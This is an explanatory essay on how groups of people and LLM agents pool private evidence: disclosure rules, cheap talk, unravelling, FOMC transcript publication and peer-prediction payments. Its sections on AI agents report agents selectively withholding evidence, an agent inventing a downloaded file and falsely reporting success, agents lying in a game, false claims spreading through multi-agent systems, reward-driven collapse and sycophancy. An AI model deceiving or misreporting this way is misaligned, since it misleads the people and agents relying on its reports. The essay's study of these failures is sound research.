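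Mansuri and colleagues tested forced disclosure with four models by replacing each agent's public answer with its private one. The gain from discussion increased only for GPT-4o-mini, an older model whose public and private answers had often differed. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were already giving the group their private answers, so a disclosure rule has no effect on models like these.

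The reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that counted against it. The hiring task shows how much damage this can do even when no model says anything false.

Five agents compare two candidates by counting the favourable findings about each. A shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore starts with a count of four to three for the weaker candidate, although all nineteen findings together favour the stronger by eleven to eight. If each agent discloses only the private finding that supports its current choice, everyone then counts eight to three for the weaker candidate, and the group becomes more confident of the wrong answer even though all five disclosures are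 true.

GPT-4o-mini was less skilled than the reasoning models at using shared evidence, but it disclosed the decisive findings more often and gained more from discussion. Groups of any model almost never chose correctly until their members had shared enough evidence. Mansuri and colleagues' formula includes opinions but not evidence, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start. Those recoveries came when members disclosed hidden findings.

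*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) measures what a group loses when its agents exchange probabilities instead of evidence. One agent saw a customer's order, another saw the specifications of the product that arrived, and they had to decide whether the product matched the order. When the agents exchanged only their probabilities of a match, combining them by the best available formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications, a language model that read them was right in all 60. Two of the three models tested reported exactly the right probabilities, so for those two the 16 errors came from exchanging only probabilities, not from bad judgement.

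In another task, where three agents each had an independent sensor reading about the same machine, probabilities were enough to recover the exact answer. The same formula did this for every pattern of readings with those two models.

### Larger bodies of evidence

A rule that agents must disclose everything becomes harder to use as the evidence grows. Chu and Shen tested this with a service manual that lists a yes-or-no decision for each of many error codes. One agent has the manual, and another has the code that came up. Without the code, the first agent must either send the whole manual or send part of it and risk leaving out the right entry.

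Messages were limited to 64 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). When one agent sent as many manual entries as would fit, 74 of 100 answers were right. All 100 were right when the second agent named the code first and the other sent back only the entry for that code. For manuals of up to 64 entries, this advantage disappeared when software compressed the list so that all of it fit.

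Chu and Shen then gave the larger of their two Qwen models a compressed manual of 1,024 entries. The model received the complete list but found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 when allowed eight times as much reasoning. Asking for the code first also gave 25 out of 25, with much shorter messages. Three mistakes are not much evidence, but they occurred after disclosure was complete. When a group has a large record, the amount of reasoning a model can use to read it may matter as much as the rule requiring disclosure.

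Asking first works only if the agent that knows the question asks it. The small model Gemma-4-E4B left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it did no better (35 right) than when the other agent sent as many entries as would fit (37). Asking is also easy in this task because everyone knows that exactly one entry matters. Members of a hidden-profile group do not know what they are missing, so they cannot ask for it by name.

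A group may have to shorten the record of a long discussion so that its members can read it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) examines what the group's shared memory should keep, and concludes that neither the rarest facts nor the most relevant ones are a safe choice. The decision depends mostly on the balance of evidence that remains for each option. In the hiring task, the full record favours the stronger candidate by eleven findings to eight. A memory limited to twelve findings that kept seven for the weaker candidate and five for the stronger would favour the weaker one. Trimming can therefore recreate a hidden profile from evidence that the agents have already disclosed.

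## Why would an agent withhold or misreport what it knows?

A rule can require every household to post a report on the noticeboard, but the others cannot check the report because they did not hear the telephone call. A household that wants the newcomer to get the work can post "favourable" whatever the customer said. Most of the experiments so far gave agents no reason, or no chance, to misreport. In other settings, an agent may care which option wins, resent the effort of reporting, or worry about how its report will make it look.

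### A stake in the outcome

Suppose a street is choosing one roofer for everybody, either its old firm or a newcomer, and asks two of the newcomer's cousins to look into him. One checks his workmanship and the other his prices. The two findings are independent, and each is equally likely to be bad, middling or good, worth −1, 0 or +1 to the street. If the street hires him, it gains the sum of the two values, and each cousin gains that sum plus 3. If it keeps the old firm, it gains nothing. Both cousins therefore want him hired whatever they find. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with these numbers.

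If the street believes both reports, it will hire the newcomer whenever they add up to zero or more. If a cousin with a bad finding reports it honestly, the newcomer is hired only when the other finding is good, which happens one time in three. The sum is then zero and the cousin gains 3, so he gains 1 on average from honesty. If he reports "good" instead, the street hires the newcomer whatever the other cousin says. The true sum is then −2, −1 or 0, and the lying cousin gains 1, 2 or 3. He gains 2 on average, while the street loses 1 on average.

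Economists call such reports *cheap talk*, meaning that they take no money or effort to make and nobody can check them. A cousin who knows only about prices cannot expose another cousin's lie about workmanship. Former customers' reports, by contrast, all address the same question, so they can be compared, and some payment schemes rely on this.

The street can still learn something from the cousins if it commits to refusing the newcomer when their reports add up to less than zero, hiring him when they add up to exactly zero, and hiring him only one time in three when they add up to more. A cousin who exaggerates by one step then wins a hire when the true sum is −1 but may lose one when it is 0. These effects cancel, so he gains nothing by lying. The street's expected gain is 0.15, about a third of the 0.44 it would get if the cousins were honest and it used the rule it prefers. A more complicated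 rule, which treats two middling reports differently from one good and one bad, raises the gain only to 0.16.

### Many biased agents whose reports cannot be checked

Best and colleagues mainly study what happens when the same total amount of evidence is divided among more people who share a bias. They prove that the best rule comes to depend only on the total of the reports. It accepts totals in a middle range and rejects low and extremely high ones.

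For example, suppose the total follows a standard normal distribution, the street wants to hire if it is above 0, and the people reporting want to hire if it is above −1. Their formulas then give a rule that hires between −0.51 and 1.96. A slight exaggeration matters only when the total is just below one of these limits. At the lower limit, it causes a hire worth 0.49 to the person exaggerating. At the upper limit, it prevents one worth 2.96, about six times as much. Totals near the lower limit are about six times as common, so exaggerating brings no gain on average.

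The rule turns away an outstanding newcomer 2.5% of the time, although everyone would then want him. But the street gets 73% of the value it would get from honest reports, compared with 61% if it let the people reporting have their way. Rejecting very high totals deters misreporting and does little harm, because such totals are rare when people are honest. Still, the rule never achieves the full value of honest reporting, however many people report. If each extra person brought new evidence instead of a smaller share of the same evidence, a large group would know the answer so well that the bias would stop mattering.

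This deterrent does not work well with a public noticeboard. If the street's residents could see a total of 2.5, they would want to hire the newcomer, and nobody would believe their threat to refuse him. They have to commit to refusing him in advance, or let a go-between collect the reports and pass on only a recommendation.

### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

Suppose that each cousin's finding is *verifiable evidence*, such as a signed document that he can hide but not alter. A cousin with a good finding shows it. People on the street can then infer that a silent cousin has a middling or bad finding, so a cousin with a middling one also does better to show it. Only cousins with bad findings stay silent, so people learn every finding without forcing anyone to disclose.

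The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, now known as *unravelling*, in 1981. It holds only if everyone knows the agent has the evidence, showing it costs nothing, and readers know which way the agent is biased and treat silence as bad news.

Agents can withhold unfavorable evidence when others don't know whether they have any, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose sellers have inspection certificates with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay the score they expect. If every seller has a certificate, they all end up showing it, except perhaps one with a score of zero. If one seller in four has none, and buyers can't tell which, sellers with scores below 33 stay silent. Half the silent sellers have no certificate and would average 50 if inspected, while the other half are hiding scores that average 17. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they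 pay them all 33. Even if 99% of sellers have certificates, those who score below 9 stay silent.

Disclosure costs have a similar effect. If every seller has a certificate but showing it costs the equivalent of ten points, sellers who score below 20 keep quiet. A seller who scores exactly 20 would net 10 by showing the certificate, which equals the average score of the silent sellers.

For software agents, an automatic log can remove the first of these obstacles. Even a log that records only which agents received a document, not its contents, would let the others draw conclusions from an agent's silence. But this helps only with strategic silence. The van buyer who never mentions the service record is not hiding it, so the other buyers would be wrong to take the silence as bad news about van A.

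### When reporting takes effort

People who want the same outcome and cannot falsify their information may still stay silent if reporting is inconvenient. Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart (2018), in *Information aggregation with costly reporting*, give the example of residents deciding whether to speak at a council meeting about a local policy. In their model, each resident has a private signal, and reporting it reduces the resident's payoff by a fraction c of the value they place on a correct decision. Residents decide simultaneously whether to report. The council shares their aim and takes both reports and silences into account.

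In a large town, the only residents who speak are those with extreme signals in one direction. Suppose c is 5% and the council will reject the policy unless somebody speaks for it. A resident with moderate evidence stays home, expecting someone else to have stronger evidence. One strong report is enough to change the council's mind. If the policy is bad, almost certainly nobody has evidence that strong, and the council correctly rejects it. If the policy is good, about three people speak on average, but there is a 5% chance that nobody does and the council wrongly rejects it. These numbers are about the same for ten thousand residents as for a million.

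The chance of error settles at c because residents speak only if the benefit is worth the cost. If a good policy would pass more than 95% of the time without a given resident's report, that report could raise its chance of passing by less than 5 percentage points, which is too little to justify speaking.

Osborne and colleagues also find that the council can do no better by committing in advance to a rule that treats all residents alike, whether the rule sets a quorum or punishes certain reports. It can do better by naming a fixed number of residents, listening only to them, and threatening to choose the option that looks worse unless all of them report. With enough residents on the list, each knows that staying silent would almost certainly lead to the wrong decision, so they all speak. The list needn't grow with the town, so the average effort per resident falls towards zero as the town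 gets larger. The council could also make silent residents compensate those who speak, which achieves the best possible balance between accuracy and effort in a town of any size.

Legally requiring a random sample of residents to report would presumably work like the list, but without the threat. When reporting is burdensome, requiring everyone to disclose wastes effort that a moderate sample would save.

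### Reports that matter only when they are decisive

Voting gives agents another reason not to reveal their signals, even when they all want the same thing. Suppose the nine households that share a roof will hire the newcomer only if all nine vote for him, and one household has heard an unfavourable report. Its vote changes the outcome only if the other eight vote to hire. If those eight are following their own reports, there are eight favourable reports against one, and the odds that he is good are 376 to 1. The household therefore votes to hire him, against its own evidence.

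If the others reason the same way, eight votes to hire no longer mean eight favourable reports. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this problem for juries in 1998, and their method implies that households with unfavourable reports vote to hire 77% of the time. The group then hires a bad newcomer 20% of the time and misses a good one 48% of the time, whereas a simple majority of honest votes is wrong only 9.9% of the time.

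Posting the reports before the vote solves the problem if all nine households want the same thing, because then none of them has a reason to lie. It may fail if some are more cautious than others. Hiring requires a unanimous vote, so a report matters only when it changes the most cautious household's vote. In that case, a less cautious household already wants to hire, so it does best to claim that its report was favourable, even if it wasn't.

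David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen proved in 2006 that when a decision must be unanimous, debate can reveal everyone's signals only if it is common knowledge that all members always want the same thing. Under majority rule, honest debate is sometimes possible without that condition. A group that depends on honest reports therefore has a reason not to give every member a veto.

### Reputation and the Federal Reserve's transcripts

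The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a natural experiment on reputation. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that no record of the tapes survived. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish these after five years, and later extended the policy to future meetings. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would stop trying out half-formed ideas.

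*Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) compared discussions before and after the change and found that members became more reluctant to voice disagreement about both interest rates and the direction of future policy. The paper examined discussions because formal votes hide most disagreement. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) reports that only 7.5% of votes were dissents, but that members disagreed about 30% of the time in discussions of short-term rates.

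Publication can also make people work harder. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, set out to measure both effects. In the theory they draw on, members who want to look expert prepare more when outsiders can judge them. Members unsure of their ability also tend to conform, to avoid being the only one who is wrong, while more confident members may exaggerate their differences with others.

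Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members in office at the time of the change, from four years before it to four years after. In the two main parts of each meeting, members presented their prepared views of the economy and then responded to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

| Average change per member after publication | Economy discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
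| Separate statements | no clear change | −16% |
| Questions | no clear change | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

Members were reading out longer and more technical statements, and they debated policy with each other less. But the table may also reflect other changes in the 1990s. For example, the Federal Reserve decided to edit the published transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections.

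Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with those who had about 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, since newcomers have more of a reputation to establish. In the economy discussion, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% relative to the veterans', and they covered a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they made fewer statements, their questions fell by about half relative to the veterans', and they sounded less like dissenters. They appear to have prepared more and then conformed more. They also gained influence over which topics their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

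Two of these results are weaker than they look. The fall in newcomers' dissent is based on dissent predicted statistically from the topics they discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used the dissents that Meade had identified by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not significant. When they repeated the analysis with an imaginary rule change in 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economy discussion seemed to respond about as strongly as it had to the real change, although that result was not statistically significant.

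The Federal Reserve's transcripts showed what members said, but a member could still leave out an awkward figure. Forced disclosure would instead have published the regional data and business contacts' reports each member had received. A member could then have agreed with the chairman without withholding evidence from colleagues. The Federal Reserve's experience is therefore a warning about publishing people's statements, but only indirect evidence about publishing their observations.

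### One false report among AI agents

Language-model agents also misreport, sometimes without being told to. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks that researchers had obstructed. An agent that could not download a file might invent its contents, save them under the expected name and tell the user that it had succeeded. A rule requiring every agent to share the document it was sent to fetch could therefore give the whole group a fabricated document. Agents can also mislead each other for advantage. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents playing a game about sustainability sometimes lied when they announced their intentions to their neighbours.

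In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a single false report does when every agent has to testify. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent had seen only some of the moves, but together they had seen enough to find the answer.

In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, moves to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Hannah sees the last two moves and Lucas sees only the last. When Hannah lies, she reports an extra move back to the bottle. Her account fits everything Lucas reports, so agents that trust both will look for the turnip in the bottle.

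Yan and colleagues ran 120 stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. The agents voted privately, read everyone's testimony, and then discussed it for three rounds. The researchers counted the votes of the four agents other than the potential liar. When everyone was honest, at least three of the four chose the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one key witness lied, that share fell to 14.2%. About half the failed groups agreed on the false location, and the others reached no majority. Grok 4.5 had the best results when all the witnesses were honest and the worst when one lied.

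Most of the damage happened as soon as the agents read the testimony, and discussion made it slightly worse. The three agents who had not seen the last move mentioned the liar and the honest witness about equally often, but 71% of their statements endorsed the liar's location and only 25% endorsed the honest witness's.

A disclosure rule that compels a report from an agent with reason to lie can be much worse than letting it stay silent, at least when other agents hold the same evidence. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion. When it left without testifying, the others found the right answer in 77.5% of runs. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they did so in only 31%, and the honest agents kept repeating the lie to each other.

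These groups faced a particularly harmful lie. The liar was one of only two witnesses to the final move, its false story was coherent, and the models were set to reason little or not at all before answering. A lie from a less important witness would probably do less harm.

When three sceptical observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion, groups settled on the false location 90% less often, but they also found the true one less often. The observers made the groups more hesitant but didn't help them tell which witness was lying.

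Checking claims before they spread works better, if there is something to check them against. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in each of six common systems for coordinating agents. The claim reached every agent in five of them, including systems where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. The researchers then added software that split each message into claims, compared these with confirmed claims and outside evidence, and sent contradicted ones back for correction. The final output was free of the planted error in at least 89% of runs on average, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. In a separate test, software that detected false claims but did not block them kept them out of the final output only 3% of the time.

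An automatic log can sometimes confirm a private signal, which a reference library can't do. A log of what Hannah saw would have shown the turnip going back to the pantry and no later move.

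## Can payments make uncheckable reports truthful?

Nobody logged the households' telephone calls, so the street can't check their posts. It could instead pay households for posting, with payments set so that a household earns the most, on average, by being honest. Such payments are easy to design if the truth eventually becomes known.

Suppose the street has already hired the newcomer and asks each household for the probability, q, that his work is sound. After the first hard winter, it pays the household £1 minus the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the roofs held and 0 if they leaked. A household whose real belief is p expects to earn

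1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The household controls only q, so it does best by setting q equal to p. If it is 70% sure, it expects 79 pence from saying so and 70 pence from claiming to be certain.

A payment with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) bases its payments on this one, the Brier rule, which turns the Brier score for forecasts into a reward. But the payment depends on the outcome, so it can't be calculated if the street refuses the newcomer and his roofs never go through a winter.

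### Why paying for agreement fails

When there is no outcome to check a report against, the obvious substitute is another household's report. Suppose everyone knows that nine in ten newcomers do sound work, and each customer's report is right 70% of the time. Households post without seeing each other's reports, and the street pays a household £1 if its post matches that of another household chosen at random.

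A household that hears an unfavourable report still thinks the newcomer is 79% likely to be good (0.27/0.34). Another customer's report is favourable 70% of the time if the newcomer is good and 30% of the time if he is bad. The chance that the other household heard a favourable report is therefore 0.79 × 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.3, or about 62%. If the others are honest, this household earns 62p on average by posting "favourable" and 38p by telling the truth.

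Households with favourable reports also post "favourable", so readers learn nothing from the board. The payment has made the households behave like a herd, although none has seen what the others posted.

If good and bad newcomers were equally common, the same household would have a 58% chance of a match from posting "unfavourable", so it would report honestly. In this model, paying for agreement fails whenever the public belief outweighs a single report, which is also when a cascade forms and the households most need honest reports.

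### Scoring the forecast behind a report

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the collector works out the forecast each report implies and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

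On the street, a household should put the probability that another household's report is favourable at 68.2% if the report it hears is favourable, and at 61.8% if it is unfavourable. The household posts only what it heard. Its post is then converted into the matching forecast, which is scored by the Brier rule against another household's post.

A household that heard an unfavourable report expects to earn 76.4p by reporting honestly. If it posts "favourable", the street enters a forecast of 68.2% on its behalf, although it believes 61.8%. The lie lowers its expected payment by the square of the difference, about 0.4p. A household that heard a favourable report loses the same amount by posting "unfavourable". Under the agreement payment, a household did best by naming the likelier report. Here it chooses between two forecasts. Both put the chance of a favourable report above 50%, so a household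 can report an unusual signal without betting that others share it.

But the penalty for lying is small. If the newcomer's cousin offers a household £100 to post "favourable", the street has to multiply its payments until the lie costs the household more than £100. The household's payment would then vary by about £8,800 depending on what one neighbour happened to hear.

A related scheme, the Peer Truth Serum, gives a stronger incentive for honesty per pound spent. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes it as a payment for agreement that is larger for rarer answers. The street divides the £1 prize by how often it expects each report, so a match on "favourable" pays £1.52 (1/0.66) and a match on "unfavourable" pays £2.94 (1/0.34). The household with an unfavourable report now expects £1.12 if it reports honestly and 94p if it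 lies. To outbid the cousin, the street needs payments that vary by about £1,600.

Both schemes require one agent's signal to be informative about another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that if the reference report is independent of an agent's own signal, a constant report pays at least as well as an honest one. The street's former customers all describe the same man's work, so their reports are related. But when one cousin checks the newcomer's workmanship and the other checks his prices, neither finding helps predict the other. The same is true of Alice's and Bob's coins, and of a hidden profile in which one van buyer knows about the service record and another knows about the rust. Peer prediction can therefore reward honest reports of overlapping evidence, but it can't reward agents for disclosing a fact that nobody else's evidence bears on.

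### Doing without the prior

To turn a report into a forecast, the street has to know how common good newcomers are and how reliable customers' reports are. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, gets this information from the agents. Each household posts what its customer said and also predicts what share of households will post each answer. Its answer then earns

log (actual share giving that answer / typical predicted share)

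where the typical prediction is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The household's own prediction earns a separate score, the sum over all answers of the actual share times log (predicted share / actual share). That score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

The scheme thus rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. On a long, honest street with nine good newcomers in ten, the answers earn:

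| Answer | If he is good | If he is bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Favourable" | +0.06 | −0.75 |
| "Unfavourable" | −0.11 | +0.66 |

If he is bad, 70% of households post "unfavourable", although the typical prediction was only 36%, so that answer earns a large reward. A household that heard an unfavourable report thinks there is a 21% chance that he is bad. It expects to gain 0.05 by being honest and to lose 0.11 by posting "favourable". A household that heard a favourable report also does better by being honest.

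Setting the payments no longer requires knowing the prior, but the households must still share one. Strictly speaking, the result also holds only for a very large group.

A payment can also avoid needing the prior by comparing two agents' reports on several similar questions. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a payment of this kind, devised by Yuqing Kong. Suppose two households each report on the same four or more newcomers. The street divides the newcomers into two batches and, for each batch, counts how often both households posted "favourable" (a), how often both posted "unfavourable" (d), and how often they disagreed in each direction (b and c). It then calculates each batch's determinant, ad − bc, and pays the product of the two determinants.

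If the households agree on two good newcomers and two bad ones in each batch, both determinants are 4 and the payment is 16. If either household posts "favourable" every time, both determinants are zero and so is the payment. Honest reporting gives a household the highest expected payment whatever the other household does. But a household that reverses every report earns just as much, because reversal flips the sign of both determinants and leaves their product unchanged. The argument also depends on the newcomers being alike and on each household using the same strategy for all of them.

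### When everyone sends the same empty report

Except for the determinant payment, these schemes make honesty the best choice only if the other agents are honest. Suppose every household posts "favourable" whatever its customer said. Under peer prediction with the Brier rule, each household then earns 90p. If one household posted "unfavourable" instead, it would earn only 85p, so none has a reason to switch. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, and it is *uninformative* because nobody can learn anything about the signals from the reports.

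The same assumptions as before give these average earnings per household, with the determinant payment in pounds and calculated for eight newcomers in two batches of four:

| Payment | All honest | All "favourable" | All "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 58p | £1 | £1 |
| Peer prediction, Brier rule | 78p | 90p | 62p |
| Peer Truth Serum | £1.06 | £1.52 | £2.94 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
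| Determinant | 3p | 0 | 0 |

The Peer Truth Serum figures assume that the street keeps its original expectations. If it updates them from past posts, the payment when everyone gives the same answer falls towards £1, slightly less than honesty pays. With equal weights on answers and predictions, the Bayesian truth serum's scores add up to zero, so a group gains nothing overall from either collusion or honesty. The determinant payment gives the right ranking, but it is a very noisy incentive because it averages 3p and can reach £16.

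The main objection to peer prediction is that it can reward empty reports, and economists have several replies. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a collector who knows the prior can adjust the scheme, partly by choosing the scoring rule, so that the truthful equilibrium pays more than any other.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes a mechanism for a collector who does not know the agents' common prior. Like the Bayesian truth serum, this Disagreement Mechanism asks each agent for a signal and a prediction of the others' reports. It pays each agent individually for agreement, but pays the group for disagreement. Colluding agents know one another's strategies, so each can earn more individually by agreeing more closely,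 but the group payment shrinks when they all do so. Honest agents lack this knowledge, so those with different signals continue to disagree. Among equilibria in which all agents use the same strategy, honesty pays strictly more than any equilibrium that loses information.

The exception is a *relabelling*, in which everyone posts "favourable" for unfavourable reports and the reverse. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no scheme of this general type can always make honesty pay more than relabelling. If nine newcomers in ten are good and everyone on a street swaps the words, their posts look the same as those from an honest street where nine newcomers in ten are bad. A collector who doesn't know the prior cannot tell the two streets apart. Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky for the agents because it requires extreme coordination.

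Someone with a stake in the decision can sometimes expose agents who report the opposite of what they saw. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2025) describes a company board that pays two analysts only if their reports on demand agree. Honest reports can earn the payment, but the analysts can also earn it by always reporting high demand or by both reversing what they saw. A compliance officer who cares what the firm does can prevent the constant reports, but not the reversed ones. To prevent those, the board gives the chief executive a noisy hint about what the analysts saw and lets the executive propose swapping two of its planned decisions. The swap would hurt the executive if the analysts were honest and help if they were lying, so the executive has a reason to propose it only when they are lying.

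### Copies of one model

People on a street might find it hard to agree on a code, but copies of one language model can adopt one without exchanging messages, because training changes them all at once.

Developers often train a model by sampling several answers to a question and rewarding those that match the majority, which rewards copies of the model for agreeing with each other. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that the majority answer tends to be more accurate than a single one, so when correct answers are unavailable, it can be worth learning from as long as that advantage lasts. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

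The model can also stop answering the question. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. It reached this uninformative equilibrium without being told to collude.

Such a model may still be able to produce better answers than it reports. *Co-rewarding* (2025) examined models that had collapsed in this way on mathematics, repeatedly putting the same kind of wrong answer in the box that the grader read. Their scores on programming and general-knowledge tests, which don't use the box, were about the same as before the collapse, so the reward seems to have changed what the models reported more than what they could work out.

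A bonus for varied answers can prevent the collapse if it is large enough. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, every run with the bonus at 80% of a calculated threshold collapsed, and none did at about 120%. But varied answers can still be wrong, and a group of copies that hasn't collapsed can still receive the full reward for an error they share. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the broader point that agreement among a model's own outputs does not independently guarantee that they are right.

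### A principal with its own signal

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid empty reports by scoring agents against a signal that no agent controls. A decision maker, the principal, must choose between two options, and only the chosen one produces an outcome. If the principal paid for forecasts of that outcome, agents could gain by steering the choice. The known remedy is for the principal to sometimes randomly choose the option with the worse forecast.

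In Wang and Pfeiffer's mechanism, the principal also has a private signal and asks the agents to forecast that signal instead of the outcome. Each agent sees the previous forecast, revises it using its own signal, and is paid the resulting improvement in the Brier score. The payment does not depend on which option the principal picks, so the principal can always pick the one that looks best.

A test of the scheme used simple learning programs. Every agent and the principal received a signal about one of the options, and each signal was right two times in three. The agents started with random settings and adjusted them to earn more, while the principal learned from the outcomes of its choices. After about five million rounds, a system of three agents chose as well as a Bayesian calculation using every signal.

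The test supports the idea that payments can draw out private signals, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The principal's signal was genuine by design, so agents could not profit by all sending the same uninformative forecast. The agents also had no stake in the decision. Wang and Pfeiffer propose, but did not simulate, a version for principals who have no signal. It uses peer prediction to elicit a signal from two of the agents, and it works only if those two do not collude with each other or with the forecasters.

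### Payments for language models

These programs received scores instead of money, and the scores changed how they behaved in later rounds. Language-model experiments use scores in the same way. A trained model whose parameters are fixed can't respond to a score like this. It could respond only by reasoning about a reward described in its prompt, which is a different kind of incentive.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to free-form answers. They score an answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model to predict another model's answer:

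log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from 85 fields. The expert was about one-sixtieth the size of each copy. They then took a model they had trained to deceive and taught it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, and more than it did when a much larger model graded the answers directly.

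Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so an honest report helps it less. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert with 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one with 7 billion. Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate in mathematics but less accurate in general knowledge.

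Collusion sometimes defeated the scheme. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four participants were deceiving. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants deceived, but results were mixed when three did. Participants might also exploit a fixed expert by all ending their answers with the same odd sentence. Reading one answer would then make the next much easier to predict, so they would probably all score well. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium when all the models, including the expert, share the same correct beliefs, but that condition would not hold for an expert that had not learned about the sentence.

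Chen and colleagues used the determinant payment with three different models, each with about seven billion parameters, that judged whether another model's answers were right. They used the payments to adjust each model's reporting policy without retraining the model. The accuracy of the models' majority vote rose to 87% on a set of science questions, compared with 78% for the best alternative method, and from 60% to 71% on a broad test of knowledge. On a very hard set of four-option questions, it was only 23%, which is worse than guessing.

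One of the judges improved from 57% to 86% on the science questions. It can hardly have been withholding judgements that accurate, so the payments probably moved its reports towards those of better-informed models. That is useful, but it is closer to learning from other models than to disclosing a private signal. Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent because the models run separately. The ten language-model judges discussed earlier also judged separately, but their errors were correlated. When judges share a misreading, a payment for related reports rewards it just as it would a shared insight.

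Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum against sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated opinion. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from one small model, along with a prediction of how people would answer, and used the truth serum scores as the training reward. When a user stated a view, the model changed its answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the four other models they trained showed no clear improvement on these questions.

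The 64 responses all came from the same prompt, so none was based on evidence that the others lacked. Their "private signals" were only the different directions the model's reasoning happened to take. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward can stop a model from deferring to a user, not whether it can pool scattered evidence. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the reward would also preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

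It is also unclear whether the theory explains the improvement. Rewarding the model for its predictions but not its answers also reduced sycophancy. The researchers suspect that the prompt may have contributed, because in it they told the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. When they rewarded only the answers, the model collapsed onto a single answer. Another model eventually collapsed even under the full reward, so they had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand.

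Mytsyk and colleagues also found that the Peer Truth Serum worked about as well as the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), while Robust BTS, a variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups, did not reduce sycophancy. Both successful schemes give larger rewards for rarer answers, and they conjecture that this matters more in training than whether honesty is an equilibrium. But they trained each version only once, and the scores under Robust BTS were much noisier, which could also explain its failure.

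## How much privacy does the remedy cost?

A former customer who tells one household by telephone that her new roof leaks may not want the newcomer who built it to read this on a noticeboard. Suppose the household posts everything from the call: the customer's roof leaks, she was in hospital while the newcomer worked, and the household has £20,000 to spend. Only the leak bears on whether the newcomer does sound work. Posting the hospital stay reveals private information about the customer, and posting its own budget weakens the household's position when it negotiates a price. The newcomer can probably work out from the details which customer complained, and that customer may not take the next household's call.

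The household can leave out her name, but it has to say enough about its source for readers to tell when two posts rest on the same call. Otherwise they will count that call twice. A code number for each customer would be enough, as long as nobody on the street can match the numbers to people.

### Leaks between language-model agents

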